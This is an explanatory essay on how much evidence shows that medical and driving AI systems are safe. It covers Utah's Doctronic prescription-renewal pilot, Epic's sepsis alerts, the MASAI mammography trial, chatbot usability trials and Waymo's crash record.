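Sue Brown and colleagues tested one such system, Control-IQ, in a six-month randomised trial published in 2019. They assigned 112 patients to the system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. The share of time patients spent in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with the system and stayed at 59 per cent in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Patients using the system also spent slightly less time with dangerously low glucose.

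No one in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. With 112 people, however, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7 per cent over six months, so the system's safety depends a good deal on its built-in limits. Control-IQ reduces or stops insulin when it predicts that glucose will fall too low. It gives an automatic correction dose at most once an hour, at 60 per cent of the amount the usual formula would give. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump returns to a preset rate. Patients still have to enter their meals.

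These limits make the worst errors less likely even when the prediction is wrong, and accuracy figures don't measure that kind of safety. The FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019, also through De Novo.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

The decision to renew a prescription is harder to test than the choice of an insulin dose, though it seems less serious. A patient may have developed kidney disease since the last prescription, started another drug or stopped needing the treatment, and good doctors can disagree about how much to check before renewing.

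Since January 2026, Utah has been testing whether software can decide to renew a prescription. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a 2024 statute lets a state office waive rules for companies that want to test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic, whose chatbot gives medical advice online. Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a treatment or change a dose.

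The patient proves his identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The software either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

The list has about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. State officials had outside doctors and pharmacists review the list before launch and removed several drugs on their advice.

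Doctors' supervision then shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI issues renewals itself and a doctor reviews all of them afterwards. After that, doctors review a sample of 5 to 10 per cent each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10 per cent sample, which would be much weaker than the review in the agreement.)

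Doctronic has to report how often its AI approves requests, how often doctors agree and how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy without technical trouble. But the agreement sets no level that any of these figures must reach before the next phase, so officials will have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results. IDx-DR, by contrast, would have failed its trial with a sensitivity of 80 per cent.

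The company's earlier evidence concerned a different task. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan did so in 99.2 per cent. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors. Agreement about sore throats and rashes is some evidence that the software can hold a sensible medical conversation, but officials can learn little from it about whether the software would notice that a long-standing blood pressure drug had become unsafe.

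### What 250 patients can show

Suppose doctors find no serious error in the first 250 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors.

Even this bound is slightly too low, because the AI can renew a drug wrongly only when it recommends renewal, which it did in 72 per cent of early cases. At that rate, 250 patients with one request each would produce about 180 recommendations to renew. If none were wrong, the bound would be 1.7 per cent.

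The patients also take many different drugs. If 10 of the 250 took a blood thinner, a clean record among those 10 would leave an upper bound of 26 per cent for that group. Reviewing 250 patients in each class of drug would lower each bound to 1.2 per cent, but the agreement requires only 250 patients overall.

If the second phase also had a clean record, the two phases would cover 1,250 patients and the overall bound would fall to 0.24 per cent. But by then, some patients could have taken the wrong drug for days before a doctor looked at their case.

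### How often did the doctors agree?

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of them. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

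| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wanted further checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI passed the case on | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The 91 per cent figure is a predictive value and should be compared with the 74 per cent that a program would have scored by approving every request. The AI's sensitivity was lower, at about 75 per cent. It caught 193 of the 258 cases that needed further checks and let the rest through, assuming that the doctor's view was correct and that the doctor would have renewed wherever the AI was too cautious.

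A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information and usually thought the renewal was fine, so it doesn't follow that a quarter of these patients were in danger. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97 per cent of the AI's recommendations. By that measure, the AI would have let through about 22 cases per 1,000 requests instead of 65.

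However, the second review could only improve the AI's score, because nobody seems to have rechecked the renewals that the first doctor approved. Some of those might have failed too. A fairer check would send a random sample of the renewals the first doctor approved and those the doctor didn't to a second doctor who didn't know which were which.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about black stools, a warning sign of bleeding, the reviewer would have seen nothing wrong with renewing a blood thinner. The sample was also small. With 100 recommendations, for example, an observed agreement of 91 per cent would be consistent with a true rate of about 84 to 95 per cent. The state has since started an independent review.

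Other early evidence was mildly reassuring. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these weaknesses were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited, because most measures of benefit belong to later phases.

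### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its members called on the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check whether the medicine still works. Patients who miss that chance may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

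The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. This was a good answer about the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the third, in which most patients would get their drugs without a doctor seeing the request. Officials promised to look at the data before that phase, but the value of that review depends on the standard they apply.

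The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy offered a better defence in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, which asked what the AI should be compared with. The board had described a careful doctor, but the office pointed out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little review, that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and that Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without a doctor's authorisation. Delaying a renewal also does harm. Published estimates link about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, although difficulty getting a renewal explains only some of these cases.

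That is the right kind of comparison, but the office had no error rates for any of the alternatives and conceded that some have safeguards the AI lacks. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The office also acknowledged that a full medical record is most useful for long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers.

Doctronic's AI generally works from the record of dispensed drugs and the patient's answers. Requiring it to obtain the full medical record would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason when they declined.

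The office justified this partly by saying that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most. Its own examples seem to contradict that. It noted that kidney tests matter for metformin, liver tests for statins, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder for people taking certain antidepressants, and all these kinds of drug are on the list.

The memorandum proposed tighter rules for the riskiest drugs. Flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, would be removed from the list. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, signs of stroke, interacting medicines and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients on these drugs would also need a medical visit at about 90 days and regular reviews afterwards. These rules would give the AI much less authority over blood thinners than over allergy tablets.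 That seems sensible, since 250 mixed cases could provide little evidence about either.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It wanted both provisions removed for renewals. A company that has to pay for its errors has a strong reason to look for them, whereas the doctors whose names appear on the prescriptions are partly protected from the state's licensing rules and may never meet the patient.

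### From renewals to first prescriptions

The pilot continued, and the state dropped two drugs from the list. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

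On 5 October Utah announced three more clinical pilots. In one, the company August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs for long-term conditions. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state added clearer liability rules, better links to medical records and independent evaluation, so some of the criticism of Doctronic's terms has had an effect.

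Another company, Nolla Health, lets its AI write a patient's first acne prescription after analysing photographs of the face. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a shorter version of Doctronic's review phases: a doctor reviews prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and in weekly batches for the next 400, then checks at least 10 per cent each month.

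Choosing a treatment is a bigger decision than continuing one, and 100 cases without an error would rule out only error rates above 3 per cent. But Nolla's AI can choose only from eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Errors in 3 per cent of these choices would be a nuisance, while the same error rate for blood thinners could kill people. Nolla also met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

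### The FDA's two axes of risk

States license doctors, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as practising medicine under state rules. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). So software that decides who gets a heart drug may get less federal review than a camera system that decides who should see an eye specialist.

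On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use the technology behind chatbots. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Comments were due by 19 October.

The FDA's discussion paper outlines a way of rating risk on two axes, how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four levels of independence: information that doesn't direct action, information that does, supervised action and fully autonomous action. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that functions used by patients may need tighter controls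 than those used by clinicians, because patients are less likely to recognise a mistake.

On these axes, Nolla's acne software would be highly autonomous but fairly low in potential harm once doctors stop approving its prescriptions in advance. Doctronic's software would move from supervised to autonomous between its first and second phases, and its potential harm would depend on the drug. Regulators would do better to rate its use for blood thinners separately from its use for allergy tablets, because a single rating for the product would hide the difference in potential harm.

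The FDA is considering competency tests as evidence before sale, inspired by how clinicians are trained and credentialed. A device would first be tested against benchmarks outside the clinic, and a clinical stage would then confirm whether it works as intended. One reason for this approach is that a chatbot can be asked so many different things. IDx-DR answers one question about one kind of photograph, so a single trial can test nearly everything it does, but no trial could cover every conversation a chatbot might have about 190 drugs.

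DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the software would be compared with average clinicians. This is fair if it replaces an average clinician, but a patient whose own doctor is better than average could be worse off. Averages can also hide rare disasters, since an AI could beat doctors on routine cases but occasionally renew a drug that any of them would have stopped.

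### Should some of the proof come after sale?

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). One argument for this is that ordinary use can reveal rare errors that hardly any affordable trial would catch. If an AI made a serious error once in 1,000 renewals, a review of 250 cases would have a 78 per cent chance of finding none, while 10,000 renewals in ordinary use would produce about ten.

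But the evidence would come only after those ten patients had been exposed to the error, and only if someone connected the harm with the renewal. Utah requires Doctronic to report the adverse outcomes it learns of. If Doctronic heard about one in five, it would know of two cases, which could easily look like bad luck. Monitoring is a better substitute for earlier proof when errors are visible, quick to appear and reversible, as they usually are with acne cream. It is a weaker substitute when a patient is slowly losing kidney function and may notice nothing for months.

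The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices used in certain long-term conditions. A participating maker can ask the agency not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while it supplies the device to patients in a linked Medicare payment programme and reports how well the device performs. This limits how many people face an unproven device, but some of them use it before the FDA has seen the evidence it would normally require.

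### Should an AI need a licence?

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants AIs to meet common standards before they practise, as doctors must. Legislators in several states, including Iowa and Idaho, have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

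One advantage of a licence over Utah's separate agreements is that every company would face the same test. A licence can also be limited to certain tasks, as an optometrist's covers prescribing glasses but not heart surgery. Regulators could begin with supervised practice, permit more tasks as evidence accumulated and withdraw the licence after serious failures. Utah's phases already resemble a short medical residency, but nobody has said what standard a system must meet to pass.

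A narrow licence might also limit what the health policy scholar Michelle Mello calls scope creep, in which a vendor greatly changes a tool after a customer has accepted it. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs to its list once the system has proved safe. Under a narrow licence, a record of renewing prescriptions for tablets would not be enough to justify that addition.

Passing a medical examination is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a doctor. The examination samples only a small part of what a doctor needs to know. It works tolerably well for people because those who pass have also spent years with patients and share much of the common sense that the questions leave out. An early version of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing examination in 2023, but few people concluded it was ready to run a ward. Software can answer difficult questions correctly and then fail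 on something no examiner would think to ask a human.

Some medical organisations object to AI practising independently at all. The American College of Physicians opposes letting an AI approve prescription renewals without a doctor's review at the time, because a doctor may spot a worsening illness when handling a refill request. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says that an AI practising alone should meet the same high standards as a person and doubts that it could. The clinical argument could be right even though these organisations' members have an interest in keeping the work. Researchers could test it by counting how often doctors find something important during routine renewals and how often the AI finds it in similar patients.

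An AI that prescribes would also be harder to discipline than a doctor. A doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose her livelihood, which gives her a reason to be careful that software doesn't have, so any penalty would have to fall on the company. Suspending one doctor sends a few hundred or a few thousand patients elsewhere, but suspending an AI that renewed prescriptions across a state would cut off all its patients at once, including those who used it because they had no doctor. A regulator might hesitate to do that even with good evidence of harm.

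## Does accuracy in testing lead to better results for patients?

An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it and the treatment works. Few makers of medical AI have shown that this happens. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which collects new data on patients after it begins. Only 3 had a trial that mainly measured something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

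This is partly because the 510(k) route lets a maker rely on similarity to an earlier device. Even evidence of accuracy is often missing. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for only 505 of 903 AI devices when the FDA cleared them.

### What the count could miss

Abulibdeh and colleagues used software to search PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and makers alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages for 510(k) devices and looked for papers that cited those numbers. Reviewers then read the registry entries and classified each trial by its main outcome.

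This method can easily miss trials. Some summary pages were not accessible in full, and a summary written at clearance can't include a trial that a hospital starts two years later. MedTech Dive reported an earlier count of 148 AI devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials. The new review lists no trial confined to a single country outside the United States, so it probably missed the large Swedish mammography trial described below, even though the FDA has cleared versions of the software used in that trial. The review's count of 34 trials may also be too high, because its table classes 4 of them as retrospective.

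The figure of 3 is therefore best treated as a minimum, but even ten times that number would be only about 2 per cent of devices. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) cautions that the rest aren't necessarily unsafe or ineffective. Not every device needs such a trial, since some radiology software only sharpens an image or measures an organ. The review didn't record how much authority each device had, so we don't know from it how many of the untested ones make important decisions.

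### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's own figures for the model's AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

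Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC there was 0.63. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which gives these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
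| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, though it flagged 18 per cent of all stays. About one alert in eight was correct. Many of the correct alerts would have added little, because doctors were already giving those patients antibiotics promptly. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who did not get timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each patient who might have been treated sooner.

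Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis but criticised its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a model that uses those orders can score well without giving the doctor new information.

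The model has also done poorly outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that bought the model based on Epic's figures had little idea how accurate it would be there.

### A better model, but no count of lives saved

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about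 right.

False alarms remained a burden. With each site's threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes some of the sickest patients. The model's predictions are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. This removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases in Michigan. If the model detected 60 per cent of the remaining cases, it detected only about 42 per cent of all cases.

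The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers identified sepsis partly from those orders. A false alarm could therefore be recorded as a case of sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. Testing both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

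The 2026 study didn't measure whether fewer patients died. The alerts typically came between 2 and 10 hours before patients met the definition of sepsis, which is enough time to help if staff respond. But a nurse who has seen five false alarms that morning may be slow to respond to the sixth. The new model quite possibly saves lives, and with 731 hospitals using it by August 2025, someone should have measured whether it does.

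### What the AI decided in the MASAI trial

Swedish researchers measured what happened to patients in MASAI, a trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. The trial tested whether software called Transpara could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading. The hospital's image archive made each assignment automatically after the scan, so neither the woman nor the person taking the images could influence it. In the AI group, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those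 that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

The AI therefore decided how many radiologists would routinely read a mammogram, although a single reader who was unsure could refer it to a consensus meeting. It could not clear a woman or recall her for more tests. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. That instruction makes the score look rather like a default, but radiologists recalled only 38.6 per cent of the 490 women in that group in an interim analysis, medwireNews (2023) reports. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.

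The researchers also set a safety limit before they began. After the first 80,000 women, screening had to have detected more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. It had detected 6.1, and the trial continued.

### What happened to the women

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one. These tend to be more aggressive, and counting them is a good check on whether screening missed something important.

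| | AI-supported | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent less reading, found 29 per cent more cancers and raised no more false alarms per woman screened. This is very strong evidence for the arrangement the trial tested.

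The result on interval cancers is less certain than some accounts suggest. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12 per cent fewer with AI support, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers, or about 19 more women in a group of this size, because AI would reduce the amount of reading. The upper limit of the interval fell just inside that margin.

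The higher sensitivity may also partly reflect overdiagnosis, where screening finds a cancer that would never have caused harm and the woman is treated unnecessarily. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been found within two years. Some were no doubt dangerous tumours caught early, and 53 of the extra 76 were invasive. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of MASAI's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

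The trial used one maker's mammography machines and one reading centre, where most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced. It doesn't show that the software could replace the remaining reader, because a radiologist looked at every woman's images.

### Good answers that don't reach the user

In MASAI, trained specialists used the software for one narrow task. When people with no medical training use a chatbot, much more can go wrong between the chatbot's answer and the user's decision.

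In 2024 Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read descriptions of a medical problem and had to say what might be wrong and what care was needed, from self-care to an ambulance. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

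When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group did no worse at choosing the level of care and named a relevant condition more often, in about 47 per cent of cases.

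Participants often left out important symptoms, and when a model mentioned the right condition among several, many failed to pick it out. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The team also had a language model play the patient, and these simulated patients did better than the human participants, so a developer who tested only on simulated patients would have overestimated how well people would do with the models.

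All three models date from spring 2024, more than two years ago. Newer ones may ask better questions and state the most urgent possibility more clearly, which could close much of the gap. Higher examination scores wouldn't show this, because the old models already named the right condition about 95 per cent of the time when working alone. Somebody would have to repeat the trial with ordinary users.

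Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a 2023 model. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi's clinics

The results were better at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, which worked with OpenAI in 2025 to test an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant checked the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible serious mistake, but the clinician still made the decision. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant.

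Independent doctors reviewed records from a sample of more than 5,000 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Part of the improvement may only reflect fuller notes, since clinicians who write down more look more careful to a reviewer. OpenAI supplied the model and helped to run the study.

The assistant warned clinicians without their having to ask the right question, which may be why it worked better than the chatbots in the Oxford study. Penda also coached its clinicians to respond to the warnings after finding that many initially left them unresolved. Another clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might benefit much less.

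At follow-up, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. To detect a gap that small reliably, a trial would need answers from nearly 50,000 patients, before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so fewer errors may have helped some patients without visibly changing the average.

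### Are trials too slow for software?

Developers can reasonably complain that software changes faster than researchers can test it. The MASAI trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, used version 1.7.0 of Transpara throughout, and published its final result in January 2026. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that a version may be obsolete before its trial ends. If every update needed a five-year trial, patients would have only old software or none.

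But hospitals don't replace software as quickly as developers release it, so there was ample time for a trial of Epic's first sepsis model. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it, seven years after its release and four years after the Michigan results.

The length of a trial also depends more on the outcome measured than on the software. Interval cancers take two years to appear whether software or a radiologist reads the mammogram, while Penda could count errors within months. Random assignment need not be expensive, as MASAI's automatic method shows. A hospital that plans to introduce a sepsis alert ward by ward could choose the order at random and compare deaths in wards with and without the alert. It should do this from the start, because staff may later be unwilling to work without the alert.

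Not every update needs a new trial. Researchers could run a new version of Transpara on MASAI's stored mammograms, where they already know which women developed cancer. If it selected at least as many of those women for double reading as the old version did, and no more of the others, the trial's results would probably still apply. They would not apply if a hospital let the software read mammograms without any radiologist. Chatbot updates are harder to check this way, because a new version may change what users tell it and how they understand its replies.

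Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a staged system, with studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and outcome trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. The stages are sensible, but the minimum size should depend on how common the outcome is. At MASAI's rates, a trial of 2,000 women would produce about three interval cancers in total, far too few to compare the trial's groups. In sepsis, about a tenth of patients died in some of the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, so a trial could provide more information per patient, but it would still need thousands of patients.

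### When an accuracy study is enough

Sally Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes argued in 2006 that a new diagnostic test doesn't always need its own outcome trial. If earlier trials have shown that treating a condition works, and the new test identifies the same kind of patients as the old one, then better accuracy should lead to better results for patients. A defibrillator that recognises ventricular fibrillation fits this description, because the shock follows immediately and doctors know it works. IDx-DR comes fairly close, since treatment for serious diabetic eye disease can prevent blindness.

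A more sensitive test may not meet the condition about the same kind of patients, because it may find milder cases that weren't in the treatment trials. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which AI support during colonoscopy increased detection of adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The share of patients with at least one adenoma detected rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Most of the gain was in small adenomas, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer people later developed cancer. Accuracy also isn't enough if a test predicts the wrong thing, as with the algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need.

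Finally, people have to act on the result. Suppose 100 patients at a clinic have serious eye disease, a test detects 87 of them, and 60 per cent of those go to the specialist. About 52 patients then see the specialist. Raising the test's sensitivity to 95 per cent would increase that number to 57, but raising attendance to 80 per cent would increase it to about 70. An accuracy study would measure only the improvement in sensitivity, yet the clinic might help more patients by booking their specialist appointments before they leave than by using a more sensitive test.

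## How many miles show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver?

Researchers can count the harm done by driverless cars directly, because police and companies record crashes, whereas those who test medical software often measure its accuracy and have to guess whether patients benefit. But deaths are rare. Americans drive about 92 million miles for each death on the road, so driverless cars could travel millions of miles without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

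Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher.

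Measuring the death rate precisely takes much more driving. If a fleet has had *n* deaths, chance alone could easily have moved the count by about 1.96 × √*n* in either direction. That margin shrinks to 20 per cent of the count when *n* is about 96, and at the human rate a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance.

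Modest improvements are hard to detect for the same reason. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and a car that was 20 per cent safer would cause about 44. Even then, there would be only about an even chance that the car's record proved it was safer.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* questioned testing only 100 cars, and pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But driving that many cars would no longer be a test before release, and it would produce the evidence sooner only by exposing more of the public to an unproven car.

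### Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At RAND's rate, about three people would die over that distance.

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August. One appears to be the Dallas crash that month, in which a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That leaves two by the end of June. In both, a human driver or rider ran into the back of an empty Waymo.

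Two deaths where the national rate predicts three is very weak evidence that a fleet is safer than the national average, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average would have two or fewer deaths about 43 per cent of the time.

The national rate is also the wrong benchmark. It covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's figures come from city streets. It counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. If two human drivers travel 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is calculated the second way, because its total leaves out the other car's miles.

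*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a better benchmark. In four of Waymo's five areas, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have about a 6 per cent chance of being in two or fewer, so the record is encouraging but falls just short of the usual standard of proof. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

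### Should a blameless crash count?

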